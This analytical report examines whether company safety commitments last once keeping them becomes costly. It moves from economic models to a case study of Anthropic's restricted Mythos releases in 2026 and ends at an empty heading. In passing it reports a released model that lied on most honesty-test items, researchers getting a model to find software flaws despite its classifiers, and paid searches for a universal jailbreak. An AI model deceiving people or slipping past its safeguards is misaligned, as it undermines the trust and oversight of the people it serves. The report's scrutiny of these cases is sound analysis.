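# Do safety commitments last once keeping them becomes expensive?

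## What makes a safety commitment cheap, and what it means for one to last

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to do something, or not to do it, in order to protect people from harm. Drug makers promise to finish trials of medicines already on sale, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish policies on when they will hold a model back. Companies often make such promises when keeping them costs little, and then circumstances change and keeping them becomes expensive. This report also uses evidence from promises about prices, patents and forests because they become expensive in the same way, even though nobody's safety depends on them.

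Suppose a firm makes home batteries of a new design. Nobody yet knows how often they catch fire, so the firm promises to sell no more than 100 a month. Its factory can make only 80, so it sells 80 a month with or without the promise. Then the firm opens a second production line and can make 150, with buyers for all of them. The promise hasn't changed, but keeping it now means giving up 50 sales a month.

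### The terms

The commitment is the promise to sell no more than 100 batteries. Restraint is doing what the commitment requires, which here means turning away the 101st buyer. A constraint is any other limit that already holds the company back, here the size of the factory. Economists call a limit binding if the company would do more without it, and slack if removing it would change nothing. At first the factory's size is binding and the promise is slack, but the promise becomes binding once the factory expands.

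Opportunity cost is what the company gives up by keeping the commitment. At first this is nothing, and later it is the profit on 50 batteries a month. Exit cost is everything the company loses by dropping the commitment, such as customers' trust, staff who resign, and money paid in fines or damages. A company that cared only about money would keep the commitment as long as the exit cost was larger than the opportunity cost.

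Breaking a commitment can have very little consequence. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked the outcomes of carbon targets that 1,041 firms had set for 2020. Eighty-eight firms had missed theirs, and the press had covered only three of those. Lu (2025), in a summary of the research, reports no significant market reaction after a miss. Fines can also be small relative to a company's revenue. California's law SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will then apply. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with the revenue of the AI developer Anthropic, then reportedly close to $20 billion a year, or about $1 million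 every 26 minutes.

A slack promise, which requires little more than its maker would have done anyway, is still a promise. On the normative power view, one family of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can place themselves under an obligation simply by uttering a promise, and nothing in that view requires the promise to be hard to keep. But keeping a slack promise is little evidence that its maker would keep a harder one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agreed with other scholars that states mostly comply with treaties, even with little enforcement, but disagreed that enforcement therefore matters little. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may reflect only which treaties they chose to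 sign. Where a treaty required more and some states broke it, self-interest and enforcement both mattered a good deal.

The battery firm's spotless first-year record deserves the same suspicion. An observer can't begin to find out whether its commitment lasts until the month the second line starts up.

### What can hold a company back

Four kinds of constraint recur in the cases:

- Scarce capacity: the company cannot make or serve more, for want of factories, staff or computing power.
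- High cost or missing demand: the company could supply more but would lose money on it, or would find no buyers.
- A condition not yet met: a safeguard is unfinished, or the event that would bring the promise into play has not happened.
- A regulator: the company needs an official's approval, or fears a law or enforcement action that it hopes to prevent by promising restraint (a regulatory threat).

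Several of these can hold at once, so easing one may change nothing. If the battery firm can make 150 but can sell only 90, its promise still doesn't constrain it.

Restraint is most plainly free when a regulator orders it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, recounts that Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and that the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds within days. Had Anthropic promised that week to keep the model off the market, the promise would have cost it nothing while the order stood. The threat of regulation leaves the opportunity cost unchanged but raises the exit cost, because a company that breaks its word may bring on the law it hoped to avoid. If legislators then lose interest, the promise becomes easier to drop, even though keeping it costs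 no more than before.

A company can write conditions into a safety promise. A developer's promise to stop training if its model becomes too dangerous, for example, requires nothing of the developer until a model comes near that point. Some conditions may never be met. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company committed to stopping first, so the endorsements don't require anyone to hold back until somebody brings about that agreement.

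A promise can also be slack because safety is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on an AI system bear some of the costs when it proves unsafe. They will pay more for access to a safer system, so the developer profits from some safety spending even without a promise. A commitment to spend that much or less would not change what the developer spends. This argument covers only harms that affect paying customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company has less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A commitment to prevent those harms would change the company's behavior more and cost more to keep.

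### Five outcomes when a constraint eases

Once the second line opens, the battery firm can do one of five things with its promise.

| Outcome | What the battery firm does |
|---|---|
| Kept as written | Sells 100 a month and leaves the rest of its capacity idle |
| Narrowed | Applies the cap of 100 to private homes only, and sells freely to businesses |
| Replaced by another safeguard | Lifts the cap and fits every battery with a device that cuts the power when it overheats |
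| Expired on its own terms | Had promised the cap "until a laboratory has tested the design for a year"; the design passes, and the firm sells 150 |
| Dropped | Sells 150, though the promise contained no end date or condition that would allow it |

A company can narrow a promise without changing its text by reinterpreting it. In August 2025 the AI developer xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. On xAI's account the commitment was always narrower than it looked, but to someone who read the rule literally, the company had dropped it.

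In other cases, nobody outside the company can tell which outcome occurred. Besides the 88 firms that missed their carbon targets, Jiang and colleagues counted 320 whose targets "disappeared". According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), this means the firm stopped reporting its progress or moved the goal into the future. These firms made up 31% of the sample, compared with 9% known to have failed, so counting only known failures could badly understate how many promises did not last. Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a promise was kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023, calls for future commitments to have clear definitions and some means of public verification.

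Replacement is the hardest of the five to judge. The cut-off device might prevent more fires than the cap did, and the firm could fairly say that it had served the purpose of its promise better than by keeping it. In *Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that people who promise a particular means have not promised to pursue the end in general, and that under ordinary circumstances they are not free to abandon the means because they have stopped believing in it. He allowed an exception when circumstances have materially changed and the promise cannot be revised. Most people would then say that the promiser should do what the other party would have wanted. But he warned that this duty becomes very vague, since it is hard to know what someone would have wished in a situation they never considered. The problem is worse for a promise to the public, because there is no single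 recipient who could agree to a substitute.

### Conditions stated in advance

If the battery firm had promised its cap only until the laboratory finished a year of tests, it would break no promise by selling 150 once the design had passed, because it told the public at the outset what would end the restraint. Many AI safety frameworks have this form. Anthropic's original policy was a set of what Gallagher calls "if-then" commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a certain safeguard in place, or pause. A developer that builds the safeguard and then releases the model has kept its promise, however much money it makes from the release, so not every release that follows a period of caution should count as a retreat.

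This works only if the company cannot declare the condition met whenever it likes. The Future of Life Institute complains that the 2026 proposals for a pause in AI development leave open what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would decide. The same questions apply to any conditional promise.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that hold it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In that passage, Amodei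 describes a higher standard than the company met at the time, but he gives no measure by which an outsider could tell whether Anthropic had reached it. If training begins in January, a reader relying only on that passage will have to take the company's word that it met the standard and didn't just grow tired of waiting.

A company that reserves the right to revise a commitment binds itself less than one that states the conditions under which it will revise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists an intention to update the policy from time to time. A revision is therefore not in itself a breach, because the companies said they would make revisions. But the battery firm that reserves the right to "review the cap periodically" has not told its customers what would lead it to sell more, so they have nothing to check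 the later decision against.

### Why a changed promise does not reveal a motive

Suppose that in the year the second line opened, the firm also got its first good data on fires. The data were reassuring, and the firm raised the cap to 150. Either greed or honest learning would explain the decision, and the firm's managers may not know which one moved them. Nearly all the evidence on whether safety commitments last has this problem, because constraints, risks and knowledge tend to change together. A company has often learned the most about its product in the same year it becomes able to sell much more of it, and for AI, the product may also have become more dangerous that year.

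The largest body of data on AI safety frameworks has this problem. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers, counting as a commitment any statement that bound the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Of 306 changes to such things as a commitment's scope, trigger or force, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the revised text referred only to "historical rates". Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, though when two other models recoded a sample, most of the changes were again classed as weakening. The overall trend towards weaker commitments seems fairly secure,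 but its cause is less clear, because some of the weakened commitments may have been clumsy first attempts that the developers had good reason to rewrite.

Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. An organisation that wants to look stricter than it is would produce that pattern, but Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write the accounts may simply be keen on the new measures they have added. Whatever the motive, outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without a record of changes, an observation Zhu credits to Stelling (2025) in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

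The two explanations are harder to separate when the company itself measures the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that the policy created great pressure to declare that the company's models lacked the capabilities that would require a slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Even so, his account undermines the natural test of whether a company loosened its promise only after the evidence of risk had improved, because the cost of restraint could influence how the company reads that evidence.

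Just as a loosened promise is weak evidence of bad faith, restraint that looks like a sacrifice is weak evidence of principle, because a company can gain from being seen to hold back. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have had other reasons to buy that day, and the rise does not mean that the delay did Anthropic no harm. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

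The most informative cases are those in which a constraint eased while the risk stayed about the same, because better knowledge then explains less of what the company did. A case is also more informative if the company had said beforehand what evidence would change its mind, or had tightened its promises after bad news as readily as it loosened them after good news.

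## How the cost of a promise rises when a constraint eases

To work out when the battery firm would drop its promise, we can start with how much the promise costs it. Suppose the factory can make K batteries a month, the firm has promised to sell no more than R = 100, and there are buyers for everything it could make. To earn as much as it can while keeping the promise, the firm sells K or R, whichever is smaller. At the original capacity of 80, the promise therefore costs it nothing. At a capacity of 250, the promise costs it the profit on 150 batteries a month, or 150 if we count money in units of the profit on one battery.

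The shadow price of a limit is the extra profit the firm would earn if that limit were one unit looser. At a capacity of 80, room to make one more battery is worth 1, and permission to sell a 101st is worth nothing. At a capacity of 250, the extra room is worth nothing and the permission is worth 1. This follows from complementary slackness, the rule that a limit has a shadow price of zero if the firm has not used it up. UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* gives the example of a diet in which every food that contains vitamin C contains just as much vitamin E, and people need only half as much E as C. Anyone who eats enough to get the C they need has E to spare, and would pay nothing for a vitamin E pill.

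| Capacity (K) | Sales under the promise | Monthly cost of the promise | Shadow price of capacity | Shadow price of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 250 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 1 |

At exactly 100, both shadow prices are zero because loosening either limit alone leaves the other binding. Once capacity passes 100, the shadow price of the promise jumps to 1 and stays there, while the total cost keeps rising. A firm deciding whether to drop the promise altogether will look at the total cost.

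Real factories have more than two limits. In *Duality*, Van Roy and Mason describe a car and truck plant with limited capacity for metal stamping, engine assembly, car assembly and truck assembly. At the most profitable mix, stamping and engine assembly are the bottlenecks. One more percentage point of stamping capacity is worth about $681,000 and one of engine capacity about $92,000, while extra car or truck assembly capacity is worth nothing. But if the plant adds enough engine capacity, truck assembly becomes a bottleneck instead. Similarly, a promise begins to cost something only once every tighter limit has eased.

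Shadow prices also give an early warning. A shadow price is the most a firm should pay for another unit of capacity, and above 100 batteries that price is zero for as long as the promise holds. A firm that means to keep its cap has no reason to pay for machines that will stand idle. If a firm builds a production line for 250 anyway, it may want the machines for another product, or it may expect the cap to end. Outsiders can see the construction long before the firm breaks its promise.

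### When the firm keeps its word

Suppose that keeping the promise earns the firm trust and goodwill worth 40 a month, all of which it would lose by breaking it. A firm that cared only about money would then keep the promise until capacity reached 140, where the cost of keeping it is also 40. A penalty of 150 for every month in breach would raise the exit cost to 190, and the firm would keep the promise until capacity reached 290.

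In general, such a firm keeps its word as long as

m × (S − R) ≤ E

where m is the profit per unit, S is what the firm would sell without the promise, and E is the exit cost per month. Capacity matters only through S. If customers would buy no more than 120 batteries, a factory that can make 250 doesn't endanger the promise. A higher margin can do the same damage as a bigger factory: if the profit per battery doubled, 40 of goodwill would hold the promise only to a capacity of 120.

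The penalty in this example recurs every month. A single fine of 150 would be a weaker deterrent, because at a capacity of 250 the firm gains 110 a month by breaking its promise, even after the loss of goodwill, and would earn back the fine in under two months. If the firm expects to pay the monthly penalty only one time in ten, the expected cost falls from 150 to 15, and the firm breaks its promise at a capacity of 155.

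The 40 is probably the least certain number here. Goodwill may grow with the firm, since a company with more customers has more trust to lose, and people may admire a promise more once they can see that keeping it hurts the company. If goodwill rose as fast as the cost of restraint, growth alone would never lead the company to break its promise. The model assumes that exit cost rises more slowly than the cost of restraint, which seems likely where the public gives little attention to whether companies keep their promises.

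### Restraint among rivals

So far the battery firm has had no competitors. When rivals all restrain themselves, each has a further reason to stop when business is good, as Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. The firms in their model keep prices high without a binding contract because each expects that cutting its price would start a price war.

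The condition for cheating is simplest in Rotemberg and Saloner's 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. In the model, N firms each earn Π a month by keeping to a collusive price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market and earns about N × Π that month, a gain of about (N − 1) × Π. It cheats if this gain is larger than L, the future profit that a price war would destroy. A boom raises Π immediately but doesn't change L, because demand in one month doesn't affect demand in the next.

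Suppose a price war would cost each of two firms 80 in future profit. In an ordinary month, each earns 50 by keeping to an agreed price and could gain another 50 by undercutting the other, so both keep to it. A boom doubles both figures to 100, and cheating would now gain more than the 80 it puts at risk. The firms in the model anticipate this and lower the agreed price until each earns only 80 and cheating no longer pays. Their agreement weakens in the boom but survives. Price wars appear in a cruder version of the model, in which firms must choose between full collusion and open competition.

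People in industry commonly believed the opposite, that price wars break out in recessions, and Rotemberg and Saloner conceded that someone could build a model to produce that result. They relied on historical evidence. American car production rose 45% in 1955 and fell 44% the year after, and an earlier study by the economist Timothy Bresnahan found that prices looked competitive in 1955 and collusive in the years on either side. In the 1880s, a railroad cartel between Chicago and New York had its worst price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years between 1880 and 1886 in which the railroads carried the most wheat on that route. The wheat figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since low prices could themselves have attracted the traffic. The number of days that ice closed the lakes to rival shipping is a better test, because the railroads couldn't affect it. The lakes were closed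 longest in 1881 and 1885, but 1884 had only as many closed days as 1883, a year without a price war.

The temptation to cheat during a boom also depends on whether firms have room to expand. If costs climb steeply with output, a firm that cuts its price will not want to serve every customer it attracts, and beyond a certain point a further rise in demand at the same price makes cheating less attractive. A boom should therefore make joint restraint hardest to sustain when rivals have spare capacity. The effect is also weaker if firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge.

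Safety promises differ from price collusion in ways that limit the comparison. The boom in the model is brief, whereas a new production line lasts for years. If profits in the two-firm example had doubled permanently, the future profit at stake would also have doubled, to 160, and neither firm would have cheated. Rivals who lose sales to a price-cutter have a strong reason to retaliate, but an unsafe battery harms householders, and rival makers may welcome an excuse to cut safety too. The model's firms can also see one another's prices, while outsiders often cannot see whether a company ran its safety tests properly. Buyers benefit when price collusion fails but can be hurt when companies abandon safety restraint. Even so, as in the model, the gain from breaking a safety promise can jump while the punishment stays the same.

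### Promises that were sincere when made

A promise can also fail without a boom or a new factory. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there. But once the houses exist, its best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the outset but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

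Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented something, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but fewer inventors would bother if they expected that. Kydland and Prescott point out that the problem arises even when a policymaker considers the entire future at every step. The policymaker still cannot make its later self take account of the decisions people made earlier because they trusted the plan. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, adds that the problem requires neither a conflict of interest between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

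Companies face this problem whenever a promise brings them an early benefit. Suppose a group of safety-minded engineers will join the battery firm only if they believe the cap will hold for the first ten months of the second line. Their work is worth 2,000 to the firm, and they will finish it before the line opens. Keeping the cap for ten months at a capacity of 250 costs 1,500. The firm gains 500 overall if it makes the promise and keeps it, so its managers can promise sincerely. But once the line opens, the firm already has the benefit of the engineers' work, and keeping the cap would still cost 1,500. Leaving goodwill aside, the firm drops the cap. If the engineers expect this, they won't join, and the firm loses the 500 it would have made if it could have bound itself to keep the cap.

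So a company may want a promise it cannot escape, and may ask for one while it is still easy to keep. Many governments bound themselves in a similar way through the central bank reforms of the 1990s, which the Academy traces to this line of research. The engineers don't need perfect foresight, because Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if people can only partly predict later policy. If nobody predicts it at all, the firm keeps the 2,000 and the engineers are disappointed.

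Time inconsistency and growing capacity are separate causes that can add up. Once the engineers have finished their work, the managers have one less reason to keep the promise, and the new line gives them a reason to break it. These managers may also not be the people who made the promise. Kydland and Prescott's theory treats present and future policymakers as separate players for much the same reason.

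### What a good record is worth

Outsiders want to know in advance which kind of firm they are dealing with. Imagine 200 battery firms that have all made the same promise. Half are committed to it, and the other half will weigh the financial cost of keeping it. While capacity is 80, all 200 comply because none of them can break the promise. A firm with a perfect record therefore has a 50% chance of being committed, even after ten years at that capacity.

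Now suppose all the firms have a capacity of 250. Suppose also that committed firms comply with probability 0.95, since even they may have an emergency, and the others with probability 0.2, perhaps because some of them overestimate what a breach would cost. Then 95 committed firms and 20 others keep the promise, so the probability that a complying firm is committed is 95/115, or about 83%. Of the 85 firms that sell more than 100, only 5 are committed, about 6%. These figures are invented, but compliance is evidence of commitment whenever committed firms are more likely to comply than the others. At a capacity of 80, both groups are equally likely to comply.

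Under strong enforcement, uncommitted firms again comply about as often as committed ones, because the monthly penalty of 150 makes breaking the promise unprofitable at a capacity of 250. A good record is then once again weak evidence of a firm's character. People who live with the batteries may not care why a firm complies, as long as the penalty stays.

Downs and colleagues' selection argument about treaties starts from the same weakness in good records and adds that states choose what to promise. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She doesn't consider that her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces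 by Haydn.

Downs and colleagues describe the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty as depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. With the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. These limits were slack or nearly so, in the sense used for the battery firm.

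Deeper agreements need heavier punishment for cheating. Downs and colleagues quantify this in a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country will respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. The deepest cut that any threat can support, even the threat of abandoning cooperation forever, is about 37%. Both countries would benefit from a deeper cut, but as cuts deepen, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating.

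Chayes and Chayes (1993), two of the scholars they were criticising, had argued three years earlier in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time needed to make the changes a treaty requires. They also argued that organisations don't constantly recalculate their interests. Once a rule is adopted, officials tend to follow it, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Chayes and Chayes accepted that a state's incentives can differ between signing and complying, but thought the promise itself alters the later calculation because other states are relying on it.

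They presented the general tendency to comply as a working assumption and said that nobody could verify it statistically. But they cited the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the government seriously had to decide whether to honour it. The low count could mean that states are conscientious, but it could equally mean that they sign mostly shallow treaties, which seldom become inconvenient.

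From 1954 to 1978 a treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged several times the limit, and at worst about thirty times. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied despite the expense. The managerial school, as Downs and colleagues call their opponents, credits transparency, because an inspector can see a tank but nobody sees oil going overboard at night. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Both explanations fit the keep-or-drop condition, where the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Raising either one helps, but not by much if the other is very low.

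I find the cost argument stronger for promises to refrain than for promises to act.

Lack of means is a better excuse for breaking a promise to complete something than for breaking a promise to refrain from something. A company that promised to complete a drug trial may be unable to find enough patients. But any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as Chayes and Chayes themselves observe, and any battery firm can refrain from selling its 101st battery. Ambiguity can excuse a breach of either kind of promise.

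Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements do seem to have lasted with little enforcement. They think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But those changes can also work against a treaty. Their example is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which they saw weakening as the weapons became relatively cheaper.

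### What the cases can test

If cost decides whether companies keep their safety promises, we should expect them to loosen a promise soon after other constraints ease enough for it to start limiting them, whether or not they have learned anything new about the danger. They should seldom loosen it earlier, when doing so would gain them nothing. A farsighted company might be an exception and quietly drop a promise before it becomes a constraint, while nobody is watching.

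Narrowing a promise should be more common than abandoning it, provided the public accepts the looser promise as a promise kept. At a capacity of 250, with 40 of goodwill at stake, the battery firm could raise its cap to 210. The new cap would cost it 40 a month, the most it is willing to pay.

Exit costs should matter independently of capacity. If two companies have the same amount to gain from breaking a promise, the one that faces the likelier or larger penalty should keep it longer. Removing a penalty should also have the same effect as opening a production line. At a capacity of 250, it takes both goodwill and the monthly penalty to keep the company to its promise. If a legislature repeals the penalty, the company breaks the promise even though nothing in the factory has changed.

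The two schools disagree most clearly about who will break promises. If Chayes and Chayes are right, companies should break promises mostly when they lack money or expertise or when the wording is vague, and fixing either problem should help. If the cost account is right, some of the worst failures should come from companies that had ample means to comply and broke promises everyone understood, just when complying became expensive.

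The keep-or-drop condition assumes that a firm cares only about money, which may not be true of some firms. A company that kept selling only 100 batteries a month when it could make 250, with no penalty and only 40 of goodwill to lose, would be giving up 110 a month to keep its word. A few well-documented cases like this would show that cost is not the whole explanation.

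## Scarce computing power and the limited release of Claude Mythos

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the battery factory is computing power. Every answer a model produces takes time on expensive chips, and a developer with too few chips must serve its customers more slowly, charge them more or turn some away. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Two months later, it began selling a model of the same class to the public. By then it had built new safeguards, but it had also arranged for more chips, and sceptics suspected that the April restriction had cost it very little.

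### From fifty partners to the general public

Anthropic set out the restriction on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme it created. The programme gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that was 27 years old. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.

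Anthropic did not plan to ever release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release other "Mythos-class" models. To do so, it needed to "make progress in developing" safeguards "that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not name a test that the safeguards would have to pass or anyone outside the company who would judge them.

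The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, attributes the limited release largely to the model's hacking abilities. A footnote adds that the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction.

On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or when someone seems to be using the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted, to Glasswing partners only.

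The government order mentioned earlier came three days later. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved.

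Anthropic then loosened its safeguards in steps. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Later that month it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool that doesn't let them instruct the model directly and returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. In September it released Fable 5.1, which the public could use to find software flaws but not to write programs that exploit them. In October it updated the Glasswing page to announce three tiers of access for security professionals who pass a check. In November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens. At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as described earlier.

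### Signs of a shortage

The day after the April announcement, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Bloomberg (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, and Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, both saw the memo and reported on it. OpenAI put its 2025 computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, measured by the electricity the computers draw. The figure for Anthropic was a rival's estimate, written to impress investors. Even if it was right, a company with about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity could presumably still launch a product.

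At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had rejected a plan by Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. An administration official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. There is less evidence that computing power was one of the reasons. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, a summary of the Journal's report, says that the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials worried about computing power because new users could limit the government's own access. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, which draws on the same report, attributes this worry to one source and says that the officials cited security.

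An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement that appeared in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) on May 1. But the spokesperson was answering a question about giving a few dozen more companies access to Claude Mythos, so Anthropic could have had plenty of chips for them and still had far too few for the public.

On May 6, Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, discussed the limits on customers' use of Claude at a company event in San Francisco. According to a Chinese-language summary by the website traeai, the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, and it had signed a deal for computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. This second-hand account fits what others were noticing. In a column the next day, *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026)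 wrote that people across the industry were talking about Anthropic's reliability problems. Some sceptics wondered whether it was limiting Mythos because it couldn't handle the demand. Lee reported that Anthropic said it had acted purely for safety.

The best evidence of a shortage comes from Anthropic. When it released Fable 5, it immediately gave full access to customers who paid by usage. Subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, would have the model for two weeks and then have to pay extra. Anthropic would extend that period only "if capacity allows", and it aimed to restore the model to subscriptions once it had enough. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and only for the first week.

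The price is harder to interpret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Such a large cut might mean that the shortage had eased, since a company with more buyers than chips can raise its price until some buyers give up. But the newer model may also have needed less computing power per token, and Anthropic had little reason to charge fifty large organisations the same price as the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new price was still twice that of Opus 4.8.

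### What a shortage does not explain

Anthropic was still short of chips when it released Fable 5. It dealt with the shortage by charging for usage and limiting subscribers, and it could have done the same in April by selling Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $125 per million tokens. A chip shortage explains why a company would sell less of a product, but not why it would choose buyers by whether they defend important software. A sceptic could reply that the shortage was worse in April, and that customers forgive caution more readily than outages. This is possible, but it would mean that Anthropic invented a security programme to hide a problem it openly discussed a month later.

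The two June models provide better evidence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so a customer's request should need about as much computing power on either. Yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted. A lack of capacity can't explain that difference, which remained in November after the price had fallen further.

The government may be partly responsible for the limited release. In April the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, and after the June order Anthropic needed approval to restore Mythos 5 even to American organisations. In September only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government about admitting others. During these months the government may have restricted access more than Anthropic's own caution did, because Anthropic wanted to admit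 more organisations than the government would accept. But Anthropic had built the safeguards into Fable 5 before the government issued its order.

Anthropic would have had little reason to do so much work on those safeguards if it had only been waiting for chips. It says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. It paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks, and they found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which it said carried "real costs for us with customers".

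Anthropic also seems to have been worried before any customer could have asked for the model. In February, for the first time, it held a model back from widespread use by its own staff until it had finished a 24-hour review. The model was an early version of Mythos Preview. But a day's delay was a small sacrifice, and the review checked whether the model itself might damage the company's systems.

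People outside Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was. In his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Lee mentions outside analysis suggesting that the advance might be less fearsome than Anthropic had made out. If that analysis is right, the restriction protected people less than Anthropic thought, though the company may still have believed the model was as dangerous as it said.

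### One week in June

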